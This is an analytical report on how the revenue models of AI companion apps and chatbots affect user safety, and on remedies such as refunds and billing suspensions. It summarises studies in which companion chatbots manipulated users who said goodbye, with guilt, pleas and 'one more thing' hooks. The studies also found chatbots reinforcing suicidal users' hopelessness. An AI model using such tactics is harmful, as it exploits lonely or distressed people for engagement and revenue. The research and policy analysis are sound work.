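Anh Kremer, an executive at the Minnesota provider Sagent Behavioral Health, welcomed the idea of ACCESS but was disappointed by its rates. "The economics just don't work," she said in *Becker's Behavioral Health*. If providers with many human clinicians stay out of ACCESS, patients may have to choose mainly among companies that rely on software.

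Companies can also receive money for improvement they did not cause. Robert Trestman of the American Psychiatric Association told Rebernik that depression often lifts by itself within the period ACCESS covers. People who volunteer for a digital program may be unusually motivated. A company has about eight months to submit a patient's final score, so it can choose a favorable moment to report success. If the patient then gets worse, the company keeps the credit, though CMS says it will monitor later scores.

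A 400-person randomized trial of a maternal health chatbot, described in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026), shows why a comparison group matters. After 12 months, the adjusted difference in PHQ-9 scores between the groups was only 0.23 points, whereas ACCESS can require a 5-point improvement. Many participants may have started with few symptoms, which would have left them less room to improve than ACCESS patients. Still, if both groups in such a trial had improved by 5 points, a payment based only on the chatbot users' scores would have rewarded a chatbot that made almost no difference.

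CMS plans to randomly assign about 10% of first-year participants to a control group, which will let it check for this in its own evaluation. But a company's payment does not depend on how its patients compare with that group. Trestman also doubts there will be enough data to determine which products work, because the program includes so many.

Trestman also worries about safety. A related pilot run by the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices, lets some companies use products in ACCESS before the agency has authorized them. He says this makes patients "beta testers", usually without their knowledge. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* requires companies to tell patients when a device is in the pilot and get their consent. This partly answers his concern, though an unproven product may still be unsafe.

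CMS will expand the program in 2027 to more conditions, including substance use disorder (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*), and officials want other insurers to adopt similar payments (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*). Before other insurers do, CMS could remove the penalty for psychiatric evaluations, at least for patients who report suicidal thoughts after they enroll. It could also base part of the payment on how much more a company's patients improve than similar people in the control group.

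## Do apps with different revenue models treat users differently?

If revenue models shape how chatbots behave, apps that earn money in different ways should treat the same user differently. Goodbyes are a useful test because a company that shows ads or charges per message earns more if the user keeps chatting. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps and examined the replies.

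OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges with a character, it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now," and two of the researchers judged whether the reply was manipulative. The most common tactic, used in 34% of manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Another 21% implied that the character would suffer without them, 16% hinted at a reward for staying, and 13% described restraining the user, for example by grabbing their arm.

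| App | Manipulative replies | Ads | Paid extras | How the researchers began each chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes | Random popular character |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes | Random popular character |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes | New user profile |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes | Random popular character |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes | Automated access for developers |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No | Automated access for developers |

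The paper's overall rate of 37% excludes Flourish, a mental well-being app. With Flourish included, the rate is 31% (374 of 1,200 replies). The closing discussion gives the rate as "nearly half", which matches neither figure.

Users said goodbye to the chatbot in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets. But farewells were more common in longer conversations, and appeared in more than half of the conversations in some very long groups. Manipulative replies to goodbyes are therefore especially likely to reach an app's most engaged users.

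### What a manipulative goodbye earns

De Freitas and his coauthors then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, chose a farewell from a short list and received one of six replies. In another, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated their intention to stop using it.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent, on average | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
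|---|---|---|
| A polite or neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 70.0 |

Every tactic made people send more messages, and the "one more thing" hook kept them in the conversation for an average of 98 seconds instead of 16. Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages under every tactic, probably because people wrote back to object. Enjoyment explained none of these effects. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, and in about three-quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

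Grabbing, pleading and demanding an answer clearly made people want to quit the app, but the hook and "You're leaving already?" did not. The hook, which produced the most messages, therefore seemed to carry little commercial risk. A third experiment found that it worked about as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so users didn't need to be attached for it to work. It may become less effective with repetition, though. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that people become less curious when they sense a manipulative motive.

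At the illustrative prices used earlier, the hook's 3.4 extra messages would earn about 17 cents for an app that charges 5 cents a message and just over a cent for an ad-funded app, but would cost a subscription app a third of a cent. A plea such as "I need you!" brings in less than one extra message. If it also made a subscriber with a lifetime value of $60 one percentage point more likely to cancel, the company would lose 60 cents on average. Subscription companies so have a commercial reason to remove pleas but little reason to remove hooks. This assumes that real users react like people reading about an app they have never used, and users already attached to the character may not.

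### Sorting the six apps by revenue

As expected from their incentives, the three apps with ads gave manipulative replies more often on average (43% of the time) than Replika and Character.AI (29%), which sold paid extras but had no ads. But the rates among the apps with ads ranged from 13.5% to 59%, a much wider spread than the gap between the two averages.

Two hundred farewells are enough to measure one app's rate to within about seven percentage points. But a comparison of revenue models has a sample of only five apps, even with a thousand farewells in total. Of the ten ways to choose three of these apps, three produce a gap at least this large in the same direction. Even if the three apps with ads had been the worst, chance would produce that result one time in ten. If other apps vary as much as these five, researchers would need about 30 apps with ads and 30 without to reliably detect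 a gap of 14 percentage points. Brigham and colleagues found 489 companion apps, so a study of that size is possible.

The grouping is also crude because it is based on whether an app had ads, not how much revenue the ads brought in. Talkie got most of its 2025 revenue from ads, but an app that earned very little from them would be in the same group. All five commercial apps sold extras through in-app purchases, as did the five in Rauh and colleagues' audit of dark patterns, so neither audit can compare such apps with ones that sell only a subscription.

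The most surprising result is that Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though its developer had published experiments on training chatbots to prolong conversations. Perhaps that training favored replies that were interesting rather than clingy. But the researchers reached Chai and Flourish, the two apps with the lowest rates, through automated access for developers, so they may have tested something slightly different from what ordinary users see.

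Flourish, which sold nothing at the time, gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so its true rate is very probably below 1.5%. Its lack of sales is only one possible explanation. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit. Villanova University offers the app to its students, and a university might drop an app that pressured them to stay. The researchers included Flourish because they expected it to behave well, so it wasn't a random pick from apps that sell nothing.

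The app now offers optional subscriptions from $2.99 to $19.99 a month, according to a copy of its App Store listing (Appfelstrudel, *Flourish*). If someone repeated the 200 farewells and the rate were still zero, selling subscriptions would clearly not be enough to make a companion clingy.

Character.AI has since added ads, but a new test of how its characters respond when users say goodbye would be less informative than a new test of Flourish. 404 Media reported in May 2026 that Character.AI had also replaced several of its models and tightened limits on free use while families and the state of Pennsylvania were suing it. Any of these changes could affect the responses.

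### How chatbots respond to people in crisis

Letting someone leave is only one part of safe behavior. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to suicidal users. A language model played six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. It held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with companion apps and general assistants between May and July 2026. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, checked the conversations for nine kinds of harmful behavior, such as agreeing that the person's situation was hopeless or taking the place of professional care. The table shows how often a conversation contained at least five instances.

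| Chatbot | Conversations with sustained harm | Ads |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85.0% to 92.5% | Yes |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | Yes |
| Replika | 76.7% | None in the 2025 audit |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | None as of March 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 (ChatGPT) | 16.7% | Yes, on the cheaper plans |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | No |

Products with ads again did worse on average, at 62% compared with 41%, but individual products again varied widely. Grok and ChatGPT are both general assistants that earn money from subscriptions and ads, yet sustained harm was about five times as common with Grok, so the type of revenue model doesn't explain the difference between them.

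The contrast between companion apps and general assistants is somewhat clearer. The companion apps scored 5.4% on referring people to crisis help, while the assistants scored 82.9%. But recognizing a crisis did not ensure that a chatbot behaved safely. Grok recognized the crisis in 85% of its conversations and still did sustained harm in nearly as many.

These results deserve some caution because the judge was an OpenAI model and one of the safest chatbots came from OpenAI. The simulated users sometimes wrote in Singlish, a Singaporean form of English that some models may handle badly. Liao and colleagues also say they cannot tell from their data whether the failures came from training, instructions to the model or the design of the product.

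In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied about 47,000 turns of conversation between real people and chatbots. Users of Character.AI and Replika donated some of the conversations. The rest came from an experiment in which 110 people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. The researchers sorted users' messages by type of vulnerability and chatbots' replies by type of response, then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of response to each type of message.

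When people disclosed inner distress, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice. It was 25 percentage points more likely to do so than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, while Character.AI had no dominant response and often said nothing of substance.

Replika's questions are hard to interpret as evidence about incentives, because a follow-up question can help a distressed person think through a problem and also prompt them to send another message. Chu and colleagues regard such questions as valuable and treat their decline as a warning sign. A company that charged per message would want them because each reply brings in revenue. To distinguish questions that help from those that only prolong the conversation, researchers would need to know whether the person was trying to leave and whether answering helped them.

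Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 also became less likely to ask a follow-up question about inner distress, by about 8 percentage points a week, and more likely to set limits or refer people elsewhere. Participants used the researchers' own chatbot, which had very few added instructions, so no company was adjusting it to increase revenue from them. A chatbot can therefore become less attentive to distressed people without commercial pressure, and auditors who see a similar change in a commercial app should not assume that such pressure caused it.

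The study compares quite different groups of people. After filtering, it had only 98 conversations from Character.AI and 47 from Replika, all from users who chose what to share. Chu and colleagues say their estimates describe how the systems respond, not why.

Replika's gentle manner can be a problem, because an app that avoids pressuring people can still fail them by agreeing with them. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) collected 1,674 exchanges between simulated users and Replika in 25 high-risk scenarios. They found that replies that supported the user or mirrored their emotions could reinforce harmful behavior.

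### Free and paid versions of ChatGPT

Comparing two tiers of one product removes many of the differences between companies. Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Psychotic Prompts*, did this with ChatGPT in August 2025. They wrote 79 messages containing signs of psychosis, such as paranoia or grandiose beliefs, and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and style. They sent each message to the free version available without an account, the paid version of GPT-5, and the older GPT-4o. Clinicians rated how appropriate each reply was without knowing which version produced it.

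All three versions handled the psychotic messages much worse than the ordinary ones. The odds ratio for a less appropriate reply was 25.8 in the free version and 8.5 in paid GPT-5. These ratios compare odds, not probabilities. If 5% of replies to ordinary messages had been less appropriate, for example, the ratios would imply 58% for psychotic messages in the free version and 31% in paid GPT-5. The estimates are imprecise, but the direct comparison between the two versions fairly clearly favored paid GPT-5.

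A simple explanation for the gap is that OpenAI spent less on computing for free users, perhaps by giving them a weaker model. Ads cannot explain it, because ChatGPT had none until February 2026. An attempt to prolong conversations also seems an unlikely cause, since the researchers sent only one message in each. If OpenAI did spend less on free users, then a revenue model can affect safety even when the company isn't trying to keep users talking, because it determines how good a reply the company can afford.

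Paying did not always help. Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* that the researchers found no meaningful difference between paid GPT-5 and GPT-4o. He also reports their concern that people at risk of psychosis are more likely to be poor and so may have access only to the less safe version. OpenAI has since replaced these models, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

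Comparisons between different companies' free and paid chatbots are less useful. *Evaluation of AI Chatbot Responses to a Standardized Patient Query* found that paid chatbots gave better information about a rare autoimmune disease. The median score on a standard quality scale was 42 for paid chatbots and 33 for free ones. But the paid group included Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, while the free group included Copilot and DeepSeek, so the difference may reflect which companies were in each group.

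### Rival explanations

The underlying language model probably explains a good deal of the difference between apps. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 nano handled mental health crises significantly more safely than its older GPT-4o mini. Because both come from the same company, a difference in revenue model between companies cannot explain the improvement. But revenue can affect which language model a company uses. A company that earns 21 cents a month from a free user, as Character.AI did, cannot afford to run an expensive model for that person two hours a day.

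User-written characters could explain why characters on some apps plead more than those on others. Someone may write a possessive boyfriend who grabs the user's arm, and other people may choose him for that reason. But the audit of goodbyes used popular user-made characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and Character.AI's rate was less than half that of either of the other two. Liao and colleagues tested three Character.AI characters that ran on the same model, and all three did sustained harm in at least 85% of conversations. The therapist was the worst of the three, which included a character written as a bully. Three characters out of tens of millions are too few to generalize from, but in these results the choice of character mattered much less than the choice of product.

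Companies may also influence which characters become popular. If an app's home screen recommends the characters that keep people talking longest, its revenue model could affect users even though volunteers wrote every character.

Larger safety budgets presumably help with difficult tasks such as recognizing a suicidal plan. In Liao and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.5's rate of sustained harm fell from 23% when the user had suicidal thoughts to 10% when the user described a plan, which would fit safety training aimed at explicit danger. Grok's rate rose from 65% to 100%. Yet Google is far richer than Anthropic, and sustained harm was more than three times as common with Gemini as with Claude. Some safe behavior also requires little money. Flourish, which describes itself as a small team, let every user leave.

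The age of an app's users cannot directly explain the differences between apps in these two audits, because the testers sent the same kinds of simulated users to every app. Age could still matter indirectly. If teenagers reward drama more than adults do, training a chatbot on the reactions of mostly teenage users will make it more dramatic with everyone, including middle-aged testers.

How users react also affects safety within a single conversation. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), by researchers at Vals AI and Stanford, ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. Without an instruction telling the chatbot that its user was a teenager, failures involving diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points in more than 80% of the chatbots when the teenager pushed back on an answer. An app whose users argue a lot may be more dangerous than an audit with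 polite testers suggests.

Fear of lawsuits should make companies more careful, but the companies that get sued may be the ones whose chatbots were most dangerous to begin with. Character.AI had been in court for well over a year when Liao and colleagues tested it, and it still did badly. Fear of lawsuits may also improve only the behavior that people notice, so a company concerned only with legal risk might stop its characters from grabbing users but keep the "one more thing" hook. In the experiment with the fictional app, participants rated whether its developer deserved to be sued. The score was 37 out of 100 after the character grabbed the user, and 17 after either the hook or a neutral goodbye.

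### An experiment that could separate the causes

A larger audit could record each app's language model, characters and sources of revenue, and adjust for the differences. It could not adjust for some factors, such as the founders' attitudes. To find out whether the revenue model causes unsafe behavior, a company would have to randomly assign users of one product to different ways of paying.

ChatGPT already has most of the plans needed to test this, with and without ads. Users currently choose their own plan, so people on different plans differ in income and in how much they use the product. OpenAI could instead assign new users to a plan at random and add a group that pays per message. To keep people who dislike paying from dropping out of some groups, it could give everyone the same monthly allowance and let them keep what they didn't spend. The analysis would have to include everyone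 assigned to a plan, even those who left.

Besides randomly assigning users, the company would need to start from one chatbot and train separate versions, each to increase profit from one way of paying. If every group talked to the same version, the experiment would show how prices and ads change people's behavior but not how revenue changes the chatbot's. After training, the company could give some users in each group a version trained for another group. If people who paid a flat fee got more pleas to stay from the version trained on per-message revenue than from the version trained on flat fees, the difference would come from the training, not the price.

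Testing the goodbyes would be fairly easy, since about 1,250 per version would reliably distinguish a manipulation rate of 25% from one of 30%. But two training runs with the same goal can produce different chatbots by chance, so the company would need several versions for each revenue model. Otherwise, like the audit of six apps, the test would measure each chatbot precisely but include too few of them.

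Effects on people in crisis are much harder to measure. At the rate OpenAI estimates, a study would need about 670,000 people in a group to include 1,000 with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Deliberately exposing such people to a chatbot trained only for profit would be indefensible. The company could test versions without crisis safeguards on simulated users and give every real participant the same safeguards. An independent board could monitor participants' well-being and stop any version that seemed to be harming them.

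If the versions trained on per-message revenue consistently pleaded more than those trained on subscription renewals, the revenue model would be the cause, since the company, starting model and mix of users would be the same. If all the versions behaved alike, the differences between today's apps would more likely come from their AI models, their characters or the people who run them.

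## What refunds change

Suppose a chatbot company has to give back part of what it earns by prolonging conversations. Its average profit on each extra message is then

*profit = price − cost − (share of revenue refunded × multiple × price)*

where the multiple is how many times the price a customer gets back. Prolonging stops paying when this profit reaches zero, which happens at

*required share = (1 − cost ÷ price) ÷ multiple*

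In the earlier example, a message sells for 5 cents and costs a tenth of a cent to produce. If the company only has to return the price, it must refund 98% of these messages before it loses its reason to prolong conversations. At 90%, it still makes an average of 0.4 cents a message. If it has to return three times the price, refunding about 33% of the messages is enough.

Ordinary refunds are a much stronger deterrent when a product is expensive to produce. An online clinic that charges $100 for a session and pays the therapist $60 starts losing money once it refunds more than 40% of its sessions. A chatbot company that refunds a message loses only the tenth of a cent it spent on computing, so it risks almost nothing by trying to sell another message.

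The formula covers only the revenue from prolonging conversations. If a company refunded helpful and manipulative conversations at the same rate, any rate high enough to make pleading unprofitable would make its whole business unprofitable. A multiple therefore makes sense only for a specific practice, such as charging for messages after the chatbot has ignored a goodbye.

Refunds also change little under other revenue models. A user who only sees ads has paid nothing to refund. Subscription companies gain mainly from users' attachment, and attached subscribers are probably the least likely to ask for their money back.

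### Who decides on a refund

Someone who buys messages or coins inside an iPhone app has to ask Apple for a refund. According to Apple, they sign in to a website, choose a reason and wait 24 to 48 hours for an update. The app's developer may be unable to return the money itself, because Apple's contract has barred developers from issuing refunds, according to *Appendix H In app purchase rules in Apples and Googles app stores*, an older British government document. If that rule still applies, a companion company that realized it had charged someone throughout a crisis could give them free credits instead of a refund, but these would encourage the person to keep talking.

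Apple asks developers for information before it decides on a refund. The developer can send data about the purchase if the customer has consented, and Apple's *Send Consumption Information V1* sets a 12-hour deadline for the reply. Apple often grants the refund if the developer doesn't answer in time, according to RevenueCat, which sells software to app developers. A company that wants to keep its revenue therefore has good reason to automate its replies.

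The older version of this system has twelve data fields, including how long the customer has used the app, how much they have spent in it and how much they have already had refunded (Apple, *ConsumptionRequestV1*). In 2025 Apple introduced a version with only five (Apple, *Dive into App Store server APIs for In-App Purchase*, 2025). The developer confirms the customer's consent and tells Apple whether the purchase worked, whether the customer could try a sample first, what percentage of the purchase they have used and which outcome the developer prefers. Apple considers that preference but makes the decision itself (Apple, *Refund option in App Store Server API*).

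None of the five fields covers the customer's distress or what the chatbot wrote just before the sale. The percentage used could count against a distressed person. Suppose two people each buy 100 messages for $5. One sends 25 out of curiosity and could get back $3.75. The other sends all 100 in one night because the character kept pleading, so a refund based on use would be zero. For subscriptions, Apple calculates the percentage from the time remaining, so a person who talked for ten hours a day would get the same partial refund as someone who never opened the app.

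Google gives no refund for most purchases but may make an exception within 48 hours, according to its *Apps, games, & in-app purchases (including subscriptions) refund policies*. After that, the customer has to ask the developer, which applies its own policy and the law. The 48-hour window might be enough for someone who regrets a purchase the next morning. But a person whose manic episode lasts three weeks may not realize what they have spent until it ends, and then has to request a refund from the developer that profited from the spending.

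Developers bear much of the cost of these refunds. According to 9to5Google, Google deducts all of them from developers' payouts and lets developers check who received one so they can take back the purchased items. Barnard's *Does Apple Keep its Commission After You Refund a Purchase?* quotes a clause that lets Apple keep its commission even when it refunds the customer. If Apple did this with a 30% commission, a developer would receive 3.5 cents for a 5-cent message but lose 5 cents if it was refunded. The required share would then fall from 98% to 68%. If Apple took back only the 3.5 cents, the required share would be 97%.

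### Web payments, chargebacks and withdrawal rights

When an app takes payment on its own website rather than through an app store, the company sets its own refund policy, within the law, and decides each request. If it refuses, a customer who paid by card can ask their bank to reverse the charge, known as a chargeback. The company usually loses the payment and owes a fee, and card networks can penalize businesses with too many disputes or stop them from taking cards.

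The chargeback fee matters most for small purchases. If it were $15 on a $5 bundle of messages, the company would lose $20, and the required share of disputed purchases would fall to about 25%. The company would probably lose the ability to take cards before disputes got close to that level. Chargebacks could therefore be a stronger deterrent than ordinary refunds. But banks mainly expect customers to dispute charges they didn't authorize or goods they never received, so a distressed person who agreed to pay and got every message has a weak case.

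EU and UK law generally gives people 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason, but it limits this right once they start using what they bought. For digital content, such as a picture, the right ends when delivery begins, provided the buyer agreed to immediate delivery and acknowledged losing the right. For a service, a buyer who asked for it to start immediately can still withdraw but must pay for what the company has already supplied. Someone who buys messages at 1 a.m. wants them immediately, so there may be little left to refund by morning.

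### Refunds for children's purchases

In 2014 Apple and Google settled cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, over children who had bought things in apps without their parents' permission. The FTC said one girl had spent $2,600 in the app Tap Pet Hotel. Apple agreed to repay at least $32.5 million and to get customers' express consent before charging them.

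Apple had already tried to refund parents. It emailed 28 million people who had bought something in a children's game and sent postcards when emails bounced, but received only 37,000 claims, according to a memo from its chief executive, Tim Cook, that Fortune (2014) published. That is about one claim for every 760 people, although most of the 28 million probably had nothing to complain about. The claims would have had to average almost $880 to reach the $32.5 million minimum.

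Google had to repay at least $19 million and tell every customer with an in-app charge how to get a refund. If it repaid less than that within a year, it had to give the rest to the FTC, so it would not save money when parents failed to claim. In 2012 a Google project manager had called children's unauthorized charges "friendly fraud" in an internal email, according to ITPro's *Google to pay back $19m of in-app purchases made by kids*. The FTC also alleged that Google had been sending parents who wanted refunds to the app's developer first. Google still sends customers to the developer after 48 hours.

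Amazon fought its case and lost in 2016. The following year it began offering refunds on more than $70 million of charges, and customers could claim online without calling or mailing anything (FTC, 2017). But Amazon repaid only $3.7 million, about 5% of the eligible money, between July 2017 and June 2018 (FTC, 2018). That figure probably covers most of the refunds, because customers had to claim by May 28, 2018, but it leaves out any paid outside those twelve months. Some parents may also not have wanted refunds.

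All three companies later overhauled their stores, according to Digital Trends, but refunds may have had little to do with it. Apple's order also required consent before a charge, which prevents unwanted purchases rather than reversing them. Cook told employees that the order required nothing Apple wasn't already going to do. Consent screens are also much better at stopping a young child from making purchases on a parent's phone than at stopping a lonely adult who wants to pay.

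### Epic Games and a fixed fund

Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million to settle allegations that it had used dark patterns to trick players into unwanted purchases. The FTC (2023) began emailing more than 37 million people who might be eligible for a share. It sent 629,344 payments worth over $72 million in December 2024, and the FTC (2025) announced another 969,173 payments worth over $126 million in June 2025. The average payment was about $124. If each payment went to a different person, about 4% of the people notified had received money. The FTC accepted claims until July 2025 and expected to send more payments in 2026.

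The low number of claims did not save Epic any money, because it had already paid the full $245 million. The FTC sends leftover money to the US Treasury under most of its orders (FTC, 2024). A fixed fund can therefore deter a company even if hardly anyone claims, as long as the fund exceeds what the company earned from the practice. Regulators have to estimate those earnings, which would be difficult for a chatbot that pleads with only some of its users.

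Epic also had to get players' clear consent to charges and stop locking the accounts of people who disputed them. A ban on lockouts would matter even more for companion apps, because a locked-out customer could lose someone they regard as a partner, not just games and costumes as in Fortnite. Customers might let a wrongful charge stand to avoid that risk.

Apple tells developers to revoke access to a purchase after a full refund and suggests reducing a customer's coin balance after a partial one. This is reasonable for unused coins. But if the customer spent the coins to give a companion character a longer memory or to have a closer relationship with it, taking back the purchase could change the character. A refund rule for companion apps could let the company remove unused coins but require it to preserve the character and its memories.

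### How many people refunds reach

When people have to apply for a refund, the FTC generally receives claims from 5% to 20% of those who might be eligible. When it has a reliable list of customers, it mails checks without waiting for claims, and in the year to June 2018 an average of 67% of the people on such lists cashed them. The table applies these rates to the 5-cent message, on the assumption that people who get refunds had spent as much as those who don't, although people with larger losses are probably more likely to claim.

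| How customers get the money | Share who get it | Multiple of the price needed to remove the reward for prolonging |
|---|---|---|
| They apply, at the low end of the FTC's range | 5% | 19.6 |
| They apply, at the high end | 20% | 4.9 |
| They receive a check without applying | 67% | 1.5 |
| The company credits every card automatically | 100% | 1 |

Small refunds reach fewer people. When the FTC mailed $10 checks to 53,240 customers of VGC Corporation of America, they cashed checks worth only 42% of the total. Customers of DeVry University, whose median check was $177, cashed 80%. The FTC usually doesn't mail a check for less than $10, so it probably wouldn't mail one for the $2 that the 40 extra messages cost in the earlier example.

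Automatic refunds avoid most of this loss. Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement over its Prime subscription service included automatic refunds for some customers in late 2025 and a claims process for others in 2026, according to Subscription Insider's *Amazon Prime FTC Settlement Moves Toward Claims Phase*. A chatbot company that charges per message could target automatic refunds more precisely, because it has records of what each customer paid and what the chatbot wrote before each charge.

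### Companion apps' terms and customers' complaints

Rauh and colleagues read the terms of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi for their audit of dark patterns. All five had clauses implying that users alone were responsible for how the service worked, including what the chatbot wrote and the users' own safety. All except Replika's also let the company change the terms immediately and without notice. A company with such a clause could remove a feature that someone had paid for and argue that the contract allowed it.

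The terms also specified where disputes would be heard or which law applied: California for Replika and Paradot, Singapore for Linky, and Maryland for Nomi. The researchers consider this incompatible with EU consumer rights. It could also discourage a customer in Dublin from pursuing a $10 refund.

The researchers also searched 13,984 Google Play reviews of the five apps for problems like those they had found. One Nomi customer wrote that "after it took my money" they still couldn't use what the subscription promised, and a Linky customer complained of being unable to cancel. The apps also displayed better-looking images than the researchers got in their own tests, which could mislead people into paying for image generation. Because the researchers looked only for reviews that matched particular problems, this search can't establish how common the complaints are. Existing refund rules suit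 complaints about missing or faulty features fairly well, since both Apple and Google consider whether a purchase arrived and worked, but they are poorly suited to complaints about pressure from a character.

No chatbot company seems to publicly offer refunds on grounds of distress. Some may make exceptions when a customer or relative writes to them, but a person in crisis cannot count on an unannounced policy.

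When companies have withdrawn a companion or model, the best-known remedy has been to bring it back. Luka restored erotic roleplay for Replika's existing users, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers. It is unclear how many of these customers also got money back. Someone who loses a companion four months into a $60 annual plan has a straightforward claim to $40 for the unused months, but the money doesn't replace the companion. A company that has filed for bankruptcy, as Character.AI did in October 2026, may also be unable to pay every claim in full.

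### Refunds for people in crisis

Refunds are hard for people in crisis to claim. They may overlook charges on their card statements or be too ashamed of an AI relationship to explain it to a stranger. Their attachment to the character is another obstacle. When Rauh and colleagues told Nomi's character they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, it replied, "I value our friendship and would miss you deeply." A person who mentioned a refund to their companion might get a similar answer, so refund requests, like cancellations, should not involve the character.

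Refunds also arrive after the harm. Some Fortnite players were eligible for refunds on charges going back to January 2017, almost eight years before the first payments. Even a refund the next morning can't give back a night's sleep or undo an argument with a spouse. A refund can still matter a great deal to someone who has spent $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend, but for someone who has spent $2, a refund rule is mainly useful because it might have stopped the chatbot from pleading.

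False claims are a more difficult problem. The FTC asks some claimants for documents and uses software to detect fraud, but a chatbot user has no receipt to prove distress. Requiring medical records would discourage honest claims, but if the company took users at their word, some would lie to get refunds. If people could get free messages by writing "I want to die", some would write it for that reason, and the company would find it harder to recognize those who meant it.

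If refunds depended on the chatbot's behavior, no one would have to prove that a user was distressed. When a user said goodbye and the chatbot tried to keep them talking, the company would automatically refund three times the price of any messages sent after that. At 5 cents a message, the "one more thing" hook brings in about 17 cents, so the company would refund about 51 cents each time its system caught the hook. The hook would stop making money if the system caught it about a third of the time.

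The company would have a reason to overlook its own hooks, so an outside auditor would need to check a sample of conversations. The rule would also not cover anything that prolongs a conversation before someone says goodbye, such as a quarrel that uses up a user's free messages. Some users might say goodbye repeatedly to provoke a plea and collect the refund, but the company could prevent this by having its chatbot say goodbye back.

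## What suspending charges and limiting spending change

In a billing suspension, the company stops charging a person or showing them ads while they show signs of distress or dependence, whereas a refund reaches them only after they have paid. For an app that charges 5 cents a message, suspending charges would turn the $1.96 profit on 40 extra messages at 1 a.m. into a 4-cent loss, so the company would earn nothing that night from a chatbot that pleads with someone to stay.

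No chatbot company seems to suspend charges for customers in distress. OpenAI comes closest by keeping ads out of sensitive conversations, but it still charges subscribers. Most of the evidence on related measures comes from gambling, where regulators have tried spending limits, self-exclusion and a legal duty to notice customers in trouble.

### How a billing suspension could work

If a user who pays by the message tells a companion chatbot at night that he has been thinking about killing himself, software would have to stop the charges immediately, because a human reviewer might not read the message until morning. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) sets out rules requiring online gambling operators in Britain to use automated processes to respond to strong signs of harm, and to let customers contest the result. Few people would contest free messages, so a chatbot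 company's reviewers could spend their time looking for cases the software had missed.

The British rules also require operators to monitor spending, time spent gambling and customers' contact with staff. A chatbot company could likewise look for users who suddenly buy more messages or start talking until dawn. German gambling sites also let players bar themselves for 24 hours with a "panic button", which players pressed 546,213 times in 2024, according to Meyer (2025), in *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany*. A similar button in a companion app could let users block their own purchases for a day but keep their free allowance.

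The man in the example could keep talking for free. A notice from the app, rather than from the character, would tell him that his messages were free until Thursday night and that he would never be charged for them. It wouldn't need to mention suicide, since someone else might see the screen and the software might be wrong. The app would also hide upgrades and gifts, because free messages would be little help if the character could still ask for a $10 gift.

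Charges would resume after a fixed period, such as 72 hours, unless he showed further signs of crisis. If they resumed when the company's software judged that he had recovered, the company would profit from judging too early. The app would warn him a day ahead and would not resume charging in the middle of a conversation.

A suspension changes less under a subscription. Crediting a customer for three days of a $12.49 monthly plan would cost the company about $1.25. If gratitude made a customer with a lifetime value of $60 two percentage points more likely to stay, the company would recover almost all of that. It would also still gain from the customer's attachment.

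### False alarms and cutting off access

A hypothetical app has 100,000 paying users, 1% of whom are in crisis. Its software flags 90% of the users in crisis and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not in crisis | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |

Only 15% of the 5,850 flagged users are in crisis. If the true rate of crisis among all users were 0.15%, OpenAI's weekly estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning, under 3% of flagged users would be in crisis.

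These errors are fairly cheap if the company only suspends charges. If each user normally spends $1 a day, a three-day suspension for everyone flagged costs $17,550, or about 6% of revenue over those days. The 4,950 people flagged by mistake get some free messages. If the company locked flagged users out instead, those 4,950 people would lose their companion for three days, and another 900 would lose it during a crisis.

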